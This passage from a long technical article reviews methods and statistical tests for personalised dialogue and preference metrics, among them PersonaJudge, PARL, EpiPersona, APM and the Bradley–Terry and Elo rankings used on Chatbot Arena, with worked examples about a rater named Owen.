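The own-habit baseline, which doesn't read the plot, did nearly as well as GPT-4. Because the correlations pool all reviewers, knowing which reviewers score generously helps a great deal. PerSE gained only 0.044 over that baseline, and some of this gain could come from learning which plots reviewers generally like.

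In a second test, the models predicted which of two stories written from the same premise a person preferred. With one past example per person, PerSE was right 60% of the time on average across five qualities, such as surprise and the ending, compared with 53% for GPT-4. Differences in how harshly people rate can't explain this gap, but PerSE's training on other readers' choices might, because GPT-4 had no such training.

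PerSE improved with more reviews, while most other methods got worse after four. Shuffling the reviews also changed untrained models' predictions more than PerSE's. Developers who include examples in prompts for judging dialogue should therefore run each prompt with its examples in several orders and average the scores.

The numbers don't apply to dialogue. A film score also reflects acting and music that a plot summary leaves out, and reviewers usually choose what they watch. They also write down their reasons, which dialogue raters seldom do. The design is still worth copying. It tests on new people, removes material the model may have memorised, and compares the result with each person's own average.

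### Guides that invent reasons

A model asked to explain someone's ratings will nearly always produce an explanation. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several sets of values can fit the same ratings and that the model may pick one arbitrarily. Developers can at least discard explanations that contradict the person's other judgements.

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, built this check into a method called PARL. PARL infers guides from texts people wrote (Amazon reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines), not from ratings. A model reads some of a person's texts and writes a list of criteria, then drops any that the texts don't consistently meet. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when the person's next text meets the remaining criteria better than AI imitations do.

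A text passed the test only if it met every criterion. The last column shows how much more often the person's own text passed than the most successful imitation did, across the three kinds of text.

| Model that wrote the guide | People with a usable guide | Lead over the best imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 49% to 75% | −1.2 to +0.1 points |
| Large model, untrained | 82% to 87% | −2.2 to +0.7 points |
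| Small model, rewarded only when the person's text passed | 100% | −3.1 to 0 points |
| Small model, rewarded for telling the person's text from imitations | 99% to 100% | +0.3 to +7.8 points |

The third row shows that a guide has to do more than fit the person's history, because the model learned to write criteria so general that nearly everything passed. On Amazon reviews, the person's own text and six of the seven kinds of imitation passed 100% of the time.

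The trained guides are better, but they may not be very personal. Qiu and colleagues compared each person's text with AI imitations instead of other people's texts, so a criterion such as "sounds like an ordinary customer" could earn a high reward. For Amazon reviews, 93% of real reviews passed one version of the trained guide, compared with only 27% of reviews written by a model that knew nothing about the user. But 88% to 91% of reviews written by models trained to imitate human reviews also passed. Comparing each person's reviews with other customers' reviews would be a stricter test.

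How people write can also differ from what they like to read. Owen may write curt emails and still enjoy a chatty reply. For dialogue, a developer should infer the guide from Owen's ratings, then check that it ranks the replies he liked above those he didn't.

Guides do have one advantage over learned vectors, which is that Owen can read a guide and correct it.

### Lasting preferences and those of the moment

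A fixed guide can also be right about a person and wrong about the occasion. Someone may want short answers at work and long ones about a hobby. EpiPersona tries to separate the lasting preference from the circumstances:

1. A language model turns each past choice, with its likely reason, into a vector.
2. The method replaces each vector with the nearest one from a limited list that all users share. This is meant to remove details that belonged to a single conversation.
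3. A second model combines the user's entries from this list with the new request and writes a description of what the user would want in this case.
4. An ordinary language-model judge reads the description and chooses between the replies.

The first three steps need training on many users, but handling a new user requires only some of that person's past choices. In tests on new users, the description raised the judge's accuracy on PRISM from 56.3% to 59.4%, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points on each figure. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 66.1%, well within the margin of error of about four points.

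EpiPersona was designed for conversations unlike the user's earlier ones. Its accuracy fell by 4.3 points on such conversations, while that of two methods that write a single description per user fell by 14.4 and 17.8. The researchers report that EpiPersona was about five points ahead of the best alternative on unfamiliar conversations. If these are all differences in accuracy, at least one of the simpler methods must have been about five points or more ahead on familiar ones. A developer whose users keep returning to the same subjects might do better with a single description per user.

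The smaller loss suggests that the method generalises better, but it doesn't prove that the shared list contains lasting traits. To show that, the method would need to assign a person similar entries from two separate sets of their conversations.

### A rater with no past judgements

A universal metric is the safest starting point for a new user. When P-GenRM scored replies using only the preferences of eight similar users, its accuracy on PRISM was 57.7%, compared with 63.3% for a universal model of the same size. P-GenRM reached 65.3% with the user's own past choices. Similar users' preferences did help when they supplemented the person's own history.

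A few well-chosen questions can replace some of the missing history. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, first learn from complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. For a new user, the method picks each question to be as informative as possible, then uses the answer to update its predictions, including those for preferences it never asked about. Its predictions matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning. The tasks involved medical, mathematical, social and commonsense reasoning, so the gain could differ for casual chat.

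*Agentic-Priors* (2026) starts with a language model's guess at how much a person cares about each quality, based on whatever is known about them, then corrects it using the person's own choices. This resembles shrinkage, with the guess in place of the group's average.

A bad guess can take many dialogues to correct. Suppose the model gives Owen a weight of +0.3 for inquisitiveness, but his own ratings give −0.6. With the shares from the earlier shrinkage example, his weight would still be +0.06 after 30 dialogues, −0.25 after 125 and −0.47 after 500. If the guess came from a stereotype, the group's average would have been a better starting weight.

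### Choosing a prompt by the number of past judgements

No experiment here compares all the options for one person as their ratings accumulate, so the recommendations below combine evidence with inference.

| Past judgements | Recommendation | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Use a universal metric and ask a few direct questions, such as whether a chatbot should ask about family | In the P-GenRM tests, demographic facts added 0.2 to 0.9 points on PRISM, and users' own instructions added 1.8 | Questions about known disagreements are worth more than age or occupation |
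| 5 | Show the judge all five with the rater's reasons, but rely mainly on the universal score | Up to five examples added at most half a point in the EpiPersona tests. Spoken reasons helped in PersonaJudge | Five ratings fit too many explanations to support a guide |
| 50 | Infer a guide, check it against the ratings and adapt it to each new case | With Llama 3.1 70B, guides beat raw past choices by 4.5 points on PRISM and 6.9 on Chatbot Arena | Fifty ratings from one person are enough for a useful guide |
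| 500 | Fit personal weights or train a personal model, and keep the guide as a readable explanation | On PRISM, the trained P-GenRM model beat the best Llama 3.1 70B prompt by 4.6 points | The advantage of training also holds with many ratings from one person, instead of a few from each of many people |

With 50 choices, the developer should write the guide from 40 and test it on the other ten, then repeat this with a different ten until every choice has been used for testing. Even then, the measured accuracy has a standard error of up to seven percentage points. This is precise enough to reject a guide that is badly wrong, but not to choose between two decent ones. Owen can help by reading both and crossing out any rule he disagrees with.

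## Testing whether a personalised metric has learned anything about the person

A metric can predict Owen's ratings fairly well without capturing anything about his taste. Nearly everyone, including Owen, gives good conversations high scores, and he may give so many 3s that always predicting a 3 would usually be right. Before calling a metric personalised, a developer should compare it with simpler predictors that might do just as well.

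The PersonaJudge study by He and colleagues used all these tests. Thirty-two professional raters compared pairs of AI replies and answered "A", "neutral" or "B". One task was to judge which reply was more helpful, and the other was to judge which was more harmless. Each task had 21 raters who made 100 judgements each, for a total of 4,200 across both tasks. The interface logged clicks and scrolling, and the raters later watched replays of their sessions and explained their choices aloud.

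For each rater, the researchers kept 60 judgements for testing and drew the examples in the prompt from the other 40. They tried four language models, four prompt sizes (from one to eight examples) and four kinds of example: choices alone, choices with logs, choices with spoken reasons, and choices with both. The table shows PersonaJudge's advantage in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged across these 64 settings.

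| Compared with | What beating it should rule out | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A universal judge | The rater's data made no difference | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| The own-habit baseline | The metric knows only the rater's usual answer | −1.9 | +4.2 |
| The same method with another rater's data | Anybody's examples would have helped as much | +2.8 | +4.4 |
| Guessing, where the rater departs from consensus | The metric knows only what most people think | +3.4 | +2.7 |

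### A universal judge

The universal judge should be the same model as the personalised metric, with the same instructions but no information about the rater. The personalised metric does not always beat this baseline. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that simply adding a user's profile made reward models less accurate.

PersonaJudge did best overall with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and eight examples with spoken reasons. It predicted 58.1% of the harmlessness judgements and 55.8% of the helpfulness judgements, which was 9.9 and 5.8 points better than the same model without examples. Each gain is statistically significant by itself, but picking the best of 64 settings favours those that scored well by chance. After He and colleagues corrected for the number of settings, only three of the 64 gains on harmlessness were significant, and none on helpfulness.

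The universal judges were also at a disadvantage that has little to do with taste. Raters answered "neutral" 44% of the time on harmlessness and 31% on helpfulness, while the models without examples did so at most 4% of the time. Examples from any rater would show a model that "neutral" is a normal answer.

The published per-rater results suggest that this matters a lot. Two of the 21 harmlessness raters account for the entire average gain of 2.8 points. The universal judges matched these two raters 12% and 21% of the time, presumably because the raters often answered "neutral". PersonaJudge raised those figures to 53% and 45%. For the other 19 raters, accuracy fell by 0.3 points on average.

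### The rater's usual answer

The own-habit baseline is surprisingly strong, and even a cruder version can be hard to beat. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict individual raters' labels on four language tasks. A baseline that gave every rater the same most frequent label finished ahead of five of the nine teams, although some of those teams had skipped a dataset. On irony, only the winning team beat it significantly. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) found that simple counts of each rater's labels worked about as well as a trained layer meant to capture the rater's bias.

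On both tasks, PersonaJudge did not significantly beat a baseline that always predicts each rater's most frequent label. He et al. conclude that the method complements simpler predictors rather than replacing them. That is fair for the average setting, but the average includes settings with interface logs, which usually made predictions worse. The baseline was right about 50% of the time on harmlessness and 47% on helpfulness, and the best setting was eight or nine percentage points ahead. The researchers don't report a significance test for this lead, and picking the best setting probably inflates it. Testing that setting on new judgements would give a fairer estimate.

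The prompts also left out the information that the baseline uses. When a prompt had two or more examples, the researchers chose them so that half were "neutral", regardless of how often the rater gave that answer. Telling the model how often Owen answers "neutral" might therefore be an easy improvement.

### Another rater's data

A developer can also give the metric Marta's examples and use it to predict Owen's ratings. If it predicts his ratings as well as hers, it has learned something general about the task from the examples.

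PersonaJudge was more accurate with the rater's own examples than with other raters' examples, at 47.7% versus 45.0% on harmlessness and 51.5% versus 47.1% on helpfulness. This is the study's best evidence that the examples contain information about the person. The balanced prompts make it less likely that the model was only copying how often the rater answers "neutral".

He and colleagues add that the advantage grows with the number of examples, as it should if the model is learning about the rater. On harmlessness it rose from −0.2 points with one example to 4.1 with eight, but on helpfulness it barely changed, from 4.0 to 4.2. A model can hardly learn much about a person's taste from one example, so something else probably contributed. For two helpfulness raters who seldom answered "neutral", the researchers removed that option from the predictions, which built in some knowledge of their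 habits. This can't explain the whole advantage, though, because 20 of the 21 raters did better with their own examples.

Swapping one person's data for another's is a fair test only if both sets of data cover similar topics. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that uses a user's past articles to help assign news articles to categories. Replacing a user's history with a random person's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but a model trained without any history was only 2.3 points worse than one with the right history. The swap overstated the personalisation because the random histories were often about other topics and misled the model. With histories from similar users, the loss was 3.6 points. In a separate test on users the model hadn't seen in training, it was 0.65 points, which could be chance.

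PersonaJudge largely avoids this problem because it assigned conversations to raters at random. PRISM let raters choose their own topics, so a developer would need to match topics before swapping raters' data.

Some personalised models fail the swap test. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) used several of them, including LoRe and PReF, to choose the best of 64 candidate texts for each user. Replacing each user's fitted parameters with another user's changed the score for word overlap with the user's own text by at most 0.0008, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ma and colleagues explain that the generator had already been given the user's profile when it wrote the candidates, which left little to personalise. Even if that is right, good results in this setting provide almost no evidence that the models learned individual tastes.

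### Where the rater departs from consensus

Most judgements agree with the consensus, so a metric can have good overall accuracy and still miss everything unusual about Owen. He et al. therefore looked separately at the 20% of harmlessness judgements and 23% of helpfulness judgements that differed from the majority label. PersonaJudge correctly predicted 36.7% of these harmlessness judgements and 36.0% of these helpfulness judgements.

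PersonaJudge's accuracy on judgements where the rater disagreed with the consensus doesn't by itself show that it learned anything about the rater, because random guessing among three answers would be right 33.3% of the time. The researchers call this the decisive test and argue that the accuracy must come from information about the individual, since a metric that always predicts the consensus would get none of these judgements right. There were at most about 255 such judgements for harmlessness and 294 for helpfulness, so the standard error is at least about three points, which is about the size of PersonaJudge's advantage over guessing.

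They also report that PersonaJudge departed from the majority more often when the rater did. Their figures imply that on harmlessness it departed in 60% of those cases, but also in 48% of the cases where the rater agreed with the majority. A universal judge could easily show a similar gap, because people and models are both more likely to depart from the majority when the choice is close. When PersonaJudge and the rater both departed, it chose the rater's answer 62% of the time on harmlessness and 63% on helpfulness. They compare these rates with 50%, which assumes that the two remaining answers are equally likely.

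It is unclear how much of this is personal, because He and colleagues do not report results on the same judgements for the universal judge or for swapped examples. Their evidence for what they call "genuine but modest" personalisation therefore comes mainly from the swap test on all judgements.

With numerical ratings, a developer can use a more sensitive version of this test. For each dialogue, the developer subtracts the other raters' average from Owen's score and the universal metric's prediction from the personalised one, then correlates the two differences. A metric that has learned only Owen's severity adds the same amount to every prediction, which cannot produce a correlation. With the variances of the earlier example panel, a perfect personalised metric would reach a correlation of √(0.20/0.30) = 0.82.

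### Which raters were hard to predict?

PersonaJudge's accuracy, averaged over all settings, ranged from 38% to 57% across harmlessness raters and from 39% to 66% across helpfulness raters. Accuracy was lower for raters who disagreed with the others more often (correlations of −0.46 and −0.68). *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) reports the same pattern in a task about how sentences relate. This is discouraging because people with unusual opinions have the most to gain from a personalised metric. However, some of these raters may have been inconsistent, and the study has no repeat judgements to distinguish them from people with unusual tastes.

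Raters who often answered "neutral" were also harder to predict, especially on helpfulness, where the correlation was −0.89. Much of this is a fault of the method. PersonaJudge predicted "neutral" only 11% to 15% of the time on helpfulness, depending on the model, so it was bound to do badly with raters who often chose it.

Using "neutral" seems to be a stable habit. Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who answered "neutral" more often on one tended to do so on the other (a correlation of 0.73). How predictable they were on one task was only weakly correlated with how predictable they were on the other (0.18), so a good result for Owen on one question is weak evidence that the same method will predict his answers to another.

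### Sixty judgements are too few for one person

If a metric predicts a proportion *p* of *n* judgements correctly, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 60 judgements and an accuracy near 0.5, this is √(0.25/60), or 6.5 percentage points. A metric that predicts 56% of Owen's 60 judgements correctly could therefore have a true accuracy from about 43% to 69%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two methods item by item instead of by their overall scores. This removes the effect of items that both methods get right or both get wrong. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 30% of 60 judgements, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, which is still larger than PersonaJudge's best gain on helpfulness.

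Under the same assumption, a developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting a gain for one person, at the usual 5% significance level, needs this many test judgements:

| True gain | Judgements needed from one rater |
|---|---|
| 9.9 points | 230 |
| 5.8 points | 690 |
| 2.8 points | 3,000 |

The raters in the PersonaJudge study took just under a minute per judgement, so 690 judgements would take about 11 hours, not counting time to explain the reasons for them. A developer can test for a modest gain across a group of raters, but usually can't tell which of them benefited.

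Differences in how accurately a metric predicts each rater can also be mostly noise. In PersonaJudge's best setting, accuracy on helpfulness had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across raters. Chance alone would produce about 6.4 if every rater were equally predictable. On harmlessness the standard deviation was 11.6 points, so some of those differences are probably real.

Variation in the metric's own predictions adds further noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that variation between a model's repeated answers usually matters more than the choice of test questions, so averaging several answers makes comparisons much more precise. He and colleagues drew the examples only once for each rater and setting. Repeating each prediction with different examples would have made the comparison more reliable without more judgements.

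### Splitting the data

A developer should divide the data by dialogue, so that all ratings of a conversation, including repeat ratings and ratings of single replies, are together in either the training data or the test data. Suppose four people's ratings of the cello conversation are in the training data and Owen's is in the test data. A model can then learn from the other four ratings how good the conversation was, and predict Owen's rating well without having learned anything about him.

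Splitting the data by chatbot is stricter. If one chatbot always asks personal questions and opens with "Hi, friend!", a metric might learn that Owen gives low scores to conversations with that greeting. It would do well on new conversations with the same chatbot but fail on another prying chatbot with a different greeting. Researchers can catch this by training the metric on all the chatbots except one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each chatbot. Developers usually want to evaluate a chatbot that isn't in their data yet, and Tsuta and colleagues found that an evaluator that predicts reactions to human messages can fail on machine-written ones.

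If the metric is also meant for newcomers, the developer needs a third split, by rater. *Beyond Demographics* tested the same models on familiar raters and on new ones. Knowing a rater's identity greatly improved predictions of how that person would label new texts, but it didn't improve predictions for people who weren't in the training data. Demographic facts also seemed to help with familiar raters, mainly because an unusual combination of facts identified the person. Leonardelli and colleagues' competition used only familiar raters, so its results don't show how well the systems would work for anyone else.

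### Calculating correlations and checking for change

For numerical ratings, calculate the correlation separately for each rater and then average the results. Pooling the raters can hide a complete failure, as in this example:

| | Marta, dialogue 1 | Marta, dialogue 2 | Owen, dialogue 1 | Owen, dialogue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Predicted score | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

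The pooled correlation is 0.8 because the metric correctly predicts higher ratings from Marta, who is generous, than from Owen, who is harsh. But it ranks the dialogues in reverse order for both of them, so the correlation within each rater is −1.

A metric that passes these tests can still go out of date. Owen might get used to personal questions or grow tired of a chatbot's jokes. The PersonaJudge study had no delayed retest, so it can't show how long its predictions would stay accurate.

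To check whether the metric still fits Owen, the developer can test it on his most recent ratings, kept out of the training data, and ask him every few months to rescore some old dialogues. If his new scores match the old ones as closely as they did after two weeks, his taste probably hasn't changed, and any drop in the metric's accuracy is more likely to come from new kinds of dialogue. If they match less closely, the developer should refit the metric to his recent ratings.

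### Testing with arbitrary preferences

Nobody knows a real rater's exact taste, so some researchers test personalisation on simulated users whose preferences they have chosen. But a language model can often guess these preferences from stereotypes, such as the belief that enthusiastic people like lively replies. *APM* (Arbitrary Preference Mapping; Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) prevents this by assigning the preferences at random. It tests chatbots that adapt their style to a user, but developers could use the same method to test metrics.

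1. Each simulated user has a trait that shows in their writing, such as enthusiasm or anxiety. A language model rewrites ordinary requests to match it.
2. A random draw links each trait to a quality of the replies, such as persuasiveness, and decides whether users with that trait like or dislike it.
3. The system learns from the reactions of 4,000 users, then writes replies for 1,000 new ones. It sees only two earlier requests from each new user.
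4. A language-model judge scores how strongly each reply shows the quality. The score counts in the system's favour if the user likes that quality and against it if the user doesn't.
5. The researchers repeat the test with ten random draws and average the results.

The reward is the user's preference multiplied by the judge's score. If the chatbot ignores the user, the two are independent, and the expected reward is zero because the average preference is zero. For example, if a chatbot gives everyone the same persuasive reply, the judge might score its persuasiveness at 8. Enthusiastic users like persuasion in half of the possible draws and dislike it in the other half, so the reward is +8 or −8 and averages zero. If the judge is too generous and gives the reply a 10, the reward is +10 or −10, which still averages zero.

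This protects against a serious weakness of language-model judges. When Spohn and colleagues told a model to write as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user, a judge's personalisation score rose from 1.9 to 8.9 out of 10.

The table shows how often each method beat an unpersonalised reply, leaving out ties. The percentages come from the published ratios of wins to losses.

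| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 50% | 51% |
| Examples from similar users | 50% | 54% |
| Learned vector for each user | 50% | – |
| Classifier that predicts the preferred style | 58% | 64% |
| User's true preference supplied | 62% | 74% |

The classifier worked best. Its result with Qwen rose to 69% when it saw four earlier requests from each user instead of two. Even a system that knew the true preference won only 74% of the time, partly because short factual questions leave little room for style.

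Simulated preferences can't show whether a method would work for Owen. Every simulated user with the same trait has the same preference, so the system only has to learn a rule for each group and recognise the group from a user's writing. Real people who write alike can want different things. The simulated preferences also cover only ten qualities chosen in advance, and they don't change with the situation.

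The random draw removes real patterns along with the stereotypes. If anxious people do prefer gentle replies, a chatbot that gives them such replies will serve them better, but this won't raise its APM score.

The simulated users' reactions also come from a language model, which may not respond as people do. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that people classed about 20% of the facts about a user as relevant to a given request, while language-model judges classed 40% to 60% as relevant. Ratings of personalised replies by one of these judges, Llama 3.3 70B, had a correlation of only 0.38 with people's average ratings.

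Arbitrary preferences are still useful for finding faults in a metric before hiring raters. A developer can invent a rater who takes off two points for every mention of food, add some inconsistency to the ratings, and check whether the metric learns the penalty from 50 of them. If it can't, it is unlikely to learn Owen's more complicated dislike of personal questions from 50 ratings.

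## Judging a system when its users want different things

Suppose system A gets a 5 from 60% of users and a 2 from the rest, while system B gets a 4 from everyone. A developer who compares mean ratings will release B, which averages 4.0 to A's 3.8, but one who counts votes will release A, because most users prefer it. Offering both is better than releasing either one alone, since the mean rises to 4.6 if all users get the system they prefer.

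To do this, the developer has to know who prefers which system. A personalised metric can predict that, but giving A to someone who dislikes it lowers their rating by two points, and giving B to someone who would love A lowers it by one. If the metric is right about a proportion *p* of each group, the mean rating is 3.2 + 1.4*p*, which is higher than B's 4.0 only when *p* is above 57%. At 65%, roughly the accuracy of the better personalised reward models on pairs of PRISM replies, the mean would be 4.11, achieving less than a fifth of the possible gain over B. Letting people try both systems and choose for themselves may work better.

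### When the mean is still the right summary

The mean is a sensible guide if one system has to serve everybody, such as a speaker in a family kitchen. B is then the better choice, because A's extra point for the majority doesn't make up for the two points the others lose.

Averaging ratings works when people differ in how strongly they prefer a system but not in which one they prefer. If Marta likes B two points better than A and Owen likes it half a point better, both should get B, and the mean difference of 1.25 is their average gain. Matching systems to individual users shouldn't extend to qualities that taste shouldn't decide, so a man who enjoys flattery doesn't need a system that flatters him.

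Even then, averaging depends on different people using scores the same way. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, note that it requires raters to agree on the best and worst possible outputs and to give them the same scores. They argue that this can't hold for casual chat because good replies are too varied. Differences in severity cancel out when the same people score both systems, but someone who uses the whole scale still has more influence on the result than someone who uses only 3 and 4.

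An alternative to averaging ratings is to show each person several outputs from each of two systems and ask for the percentage chance that one system is better. Researchers tested this with 90 people who read stories by four sizes of GPT-3 and by human writers. The percentages matched all five results that the researchers expected from earlier work, such as a preference for larger models, while average ratings matched only two.

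The percentages don't measure strength of feeling, though, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge. If everyone in the opening example is certain, 60% will answer 100 and the rest 0. The average answer is 60, which favours A even though A has the lower mean.

### How Elo and Bradley–Terry turn votes into rankings

Most public comparisons of chatbots use votes instead of scores. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for one. There are two common ways to turn such votes into a ranking.

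Elo, which comes from chess, updates the ratings after every vote. If models *a* and *b* have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the expected score of *a* is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

The winner then gains *K* × (1 − its expected score) points, and the loser drops by the same amount. *K* sets the size of the step and is often 32. Two models that start at 1,000 each have an expected score of 0.5, so the first winner moves to 1,016 and the loser to 984. If the loser wins the next vote, it gains 17.5 points and finishes about three points ahead, even though each model has won once.

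The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by fitting all the votes at once. It gives each model a positive strength, and the probability that *a* beats *b* is the strength of *a* divided by the sum of the two strengths. A model with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in 75% of votes. The fitting procedure chooses the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that switching from Elo to Bradley–Terry made the site's ratings significantly more stable.

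Bradley–Terry also has trouble with small samples, because it gives a model that has won all its votes an infinite strength, whether it has won two or two hundred. It also ranks models that nobody has compared. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of votes on Italian creative writing in which one Llama model beat a GPT model and o3 beat a fourth model. Nobody had compared either model in the first pair with either model in the second, but Bradley–Terry still ranked all four.

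A single vote also doesn't show how much better the winner was. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, explain how repeated votes by the same person on the same task can show this. Under the formula for reward models given earlier, widening the gap between two replies from one point to two raises the better one's share of votes from 73% to 88%, so the share of repeated votes a reply wins indicates how strongly the person prefers it. With a good method, the number of repeats needed rises by only a fixed amount each time the gap between two models' average scores halves.

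People's choices show how strong their preferences are only if the choices are somewhat random, and equally random for everyone. An erratic voter will seem to have weak preferences, and a perfectly consistent voter's choices show which option they prefer but not by how much. Arena also has too few votes per user. Aiyer and Shao cite a collection of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

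### Does every user have a different ranking?

To measure how much users differ, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, took the 115 people with at least 25 votes in a public collection from Chatbot Arena and ranked 20 models for each person, using only that person's votes. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between each personal ranking and the global one, leaving out models the person had never judged.

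| Method | Average correlation with the global ranking | 95% confidence interval | Range across users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.43 | 0.39 to 0.48 | −0.32 to 0.90 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.10 | −0.55 to 0.75 |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a global leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model. That may be true for some users, but these correlations don't establish it, because they would be low even if everybody had the same preferences.

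Users wrote an average of 59 queries each. With one vote per query and two models per vote, a typical user compares each of the 20 models about six times, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 20 percentage points. The next table shows the correlation we should expect between one user's win rates and the true ones if all users had identical preferences. This correlation depends on how much the models' true win rates differ.

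| Comparisons per model | True win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points | 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (59 queries) | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 2.5 (25 queries, the minimum) | 0.30 | 0.43 |

The Elo result of 0.43 is well within this range. The calculation is rough, and it leaves out two other sources of noise that would lower the expected correlations further: users faced different opponents, and Elo depends on the order of the votes.

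The Bradley–Terry result is harder to explain. Noise should weaken the correlation without removing it, and the Elo result shows that the same votes agree a good deal with the global ranking. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences and that Elo smooths each user's ranking toward the aggregate. But each personal Elo ranking starts with all models at the same rating and uses only one person's votes, so it has no aggregate to move toward. It seems more likely that Bradley–Terry gave unreliable estimates from so few votes. Infinite strengths and unconnected pairs would explain part of the problem, and a calculation error is also possible. Because the two methods disagree so much about the same votes, the low Bradley–Terry correlation is poor evidence about users.

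Users also wrote their own prompts, so their rankings could differ even if their tastes didn't. A programmer and a poet who would agree about every reply they both read could still rank the models differently, because some models are better at code. That is a good reason to recommend different models to them.

Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the average correlations differ from zero. The more useful comparison is with simulated users who all share the global preferences. A researcher can run it in an afternoon:

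1. Keep the pairs of models that each real user judged, in the same order.
2. Draw the winner of each pair at random, using the probabilities from the global Bradley–Terry ranking.
3. Rank the models for each simulated user and calculate the correlations as before.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times. If the real correlations are clearly lower than the simulated ones, users differ by more than noise.

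Without this step, the study doesn't separate noise from taste. Even with it, the difference could come from the prompts.

One result in the study could be evidence of real differences between users. A model given the topics and writing style of a user's queries predicted that user's Elo ratings with 35% less error than a baseline that always predicted the average user's ratings. For Bradley–Terry ratings, the reduction was 12%. However, the researchers tested on only 18 users and chose their model designs based on the error for those same users, so the gains are probably overstated.

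Moondra and colleagues studied a larger and newer Arena collection with about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models. They found that 72% of these votes cancelled out, each matched by an opposite vote on the same two models. The same share would cancel out if every voter had a 64% chance of picking the better model in each pair, so this figure alone does not establish deep disagreement.

They also found that five rankings, each fitted to a different group of votes, could together account for 96% of all votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same margin of error. A vote counted if any one of the five rankings predicted it confidently enough. A varied set of rankings can pass this test easily, because two rankings in exactly opposite orders could together predict every vote, even if people had voted at random.

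Their finding about language is more convincing. Rankings fitted to the votes in one language separated the models much more clearly than rankings fitted to random groups of votes. Some of this may reflect how well each model writes Polish or Hindi, rather than what speakers of those languages like. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate differences between users from one user's inconsistency, because the collection doesn't identify voters.

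### A leaderboard that leaves room for minorities

More votes wouldn't solve every problem with a global ranking, because very different populations can produce the same results for every pair of models. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, *a* to *f*. In the first population, 60% of people rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse. The second has ten equal groups, each with a different ranking. In both populations, the alphabetically earlier model in every pair wins 60% of the votes, so Bradley–Terry ranks the models alphabetically for both.

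Now suppose people try only the top three models:

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer *a* to *f* | 60% | 60% |
| Have their favourite in the top three | 60% | 100% |
| Prefer *f* to all of the top three | 40% | 0% |

The top three models suit everyone in the second population, but in the first they are the three that 40% of people like least. Moving *f* into third place would put everyone's favourite in the top three.

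Haghtalab and colleagues use a condition called local stability to detect such cases. A list of *k* models is locally stable unless more than 1/*k* of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In the first population, the list *a*, *b*, *c* fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer *f* to all three. The list *a*, *b* passes because 40% is less than half. A ranking is locally stable if its top one, top two, top three and so on all pass.

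Their method for finding a stable list works in rounds:

1. Draw a sample of users and ask each of them to compare several pairs of models.
2. Choose a small set of models that represents many of these users well.
3. Set aside the users who now have a model they like well enough, compared with what other sets of the same size would offer them.
4. Choose the next, smaller set using only the remaining users, and continue until the list is full.

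One version produces a ranking by building lists of increasing size and joining them end to end. A simpler version adds one model per round. In the first population, a method like this would probably start with *a*, set aside the 60% who love it, and then add *f* for the others.

For a list of *k* models, the share of users who prefer some outside model to the whole list is provably at most about 16/*k*. This bound is far weaker than the goal of 1/*k*, and for a list of 16 models or fewer it does not rule out everyone being dissatisfied. The practical case for the method therefore rests on experiments.

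In the main experiment, Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading models from LMArena (now Arena) and calculated a Bradley–Terry ranking of them for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. They then simulated users whose rankings varied around the ranking for one category. When users within a category were very similar, the global Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. With moderate variation it failed only for the top five, and with high variation it always passed. Both versions of the new method passed every time.

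These simulated users differ mainly in what they use a model for, so the experiment doesn't show how often a leaderboard fails people with different tastes. The failures occurred only when people in the same category largely agreed. The method can't use existing votes, because it has to choose which models each user compares. It also needs more comparisons as the list of models gets longer, and it assumes that users never contradict themselves, but the repeat judgements described earlier show that they do.

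*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to find a set of good models. The method assigns each user a model at random, with probabilities chosen to maximize the win rate in the worst-served group. On LMArena votes split into four language groups, an ordinary lottery for the whole population always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust version divided the probability among four models and did much better for the worst-served group.

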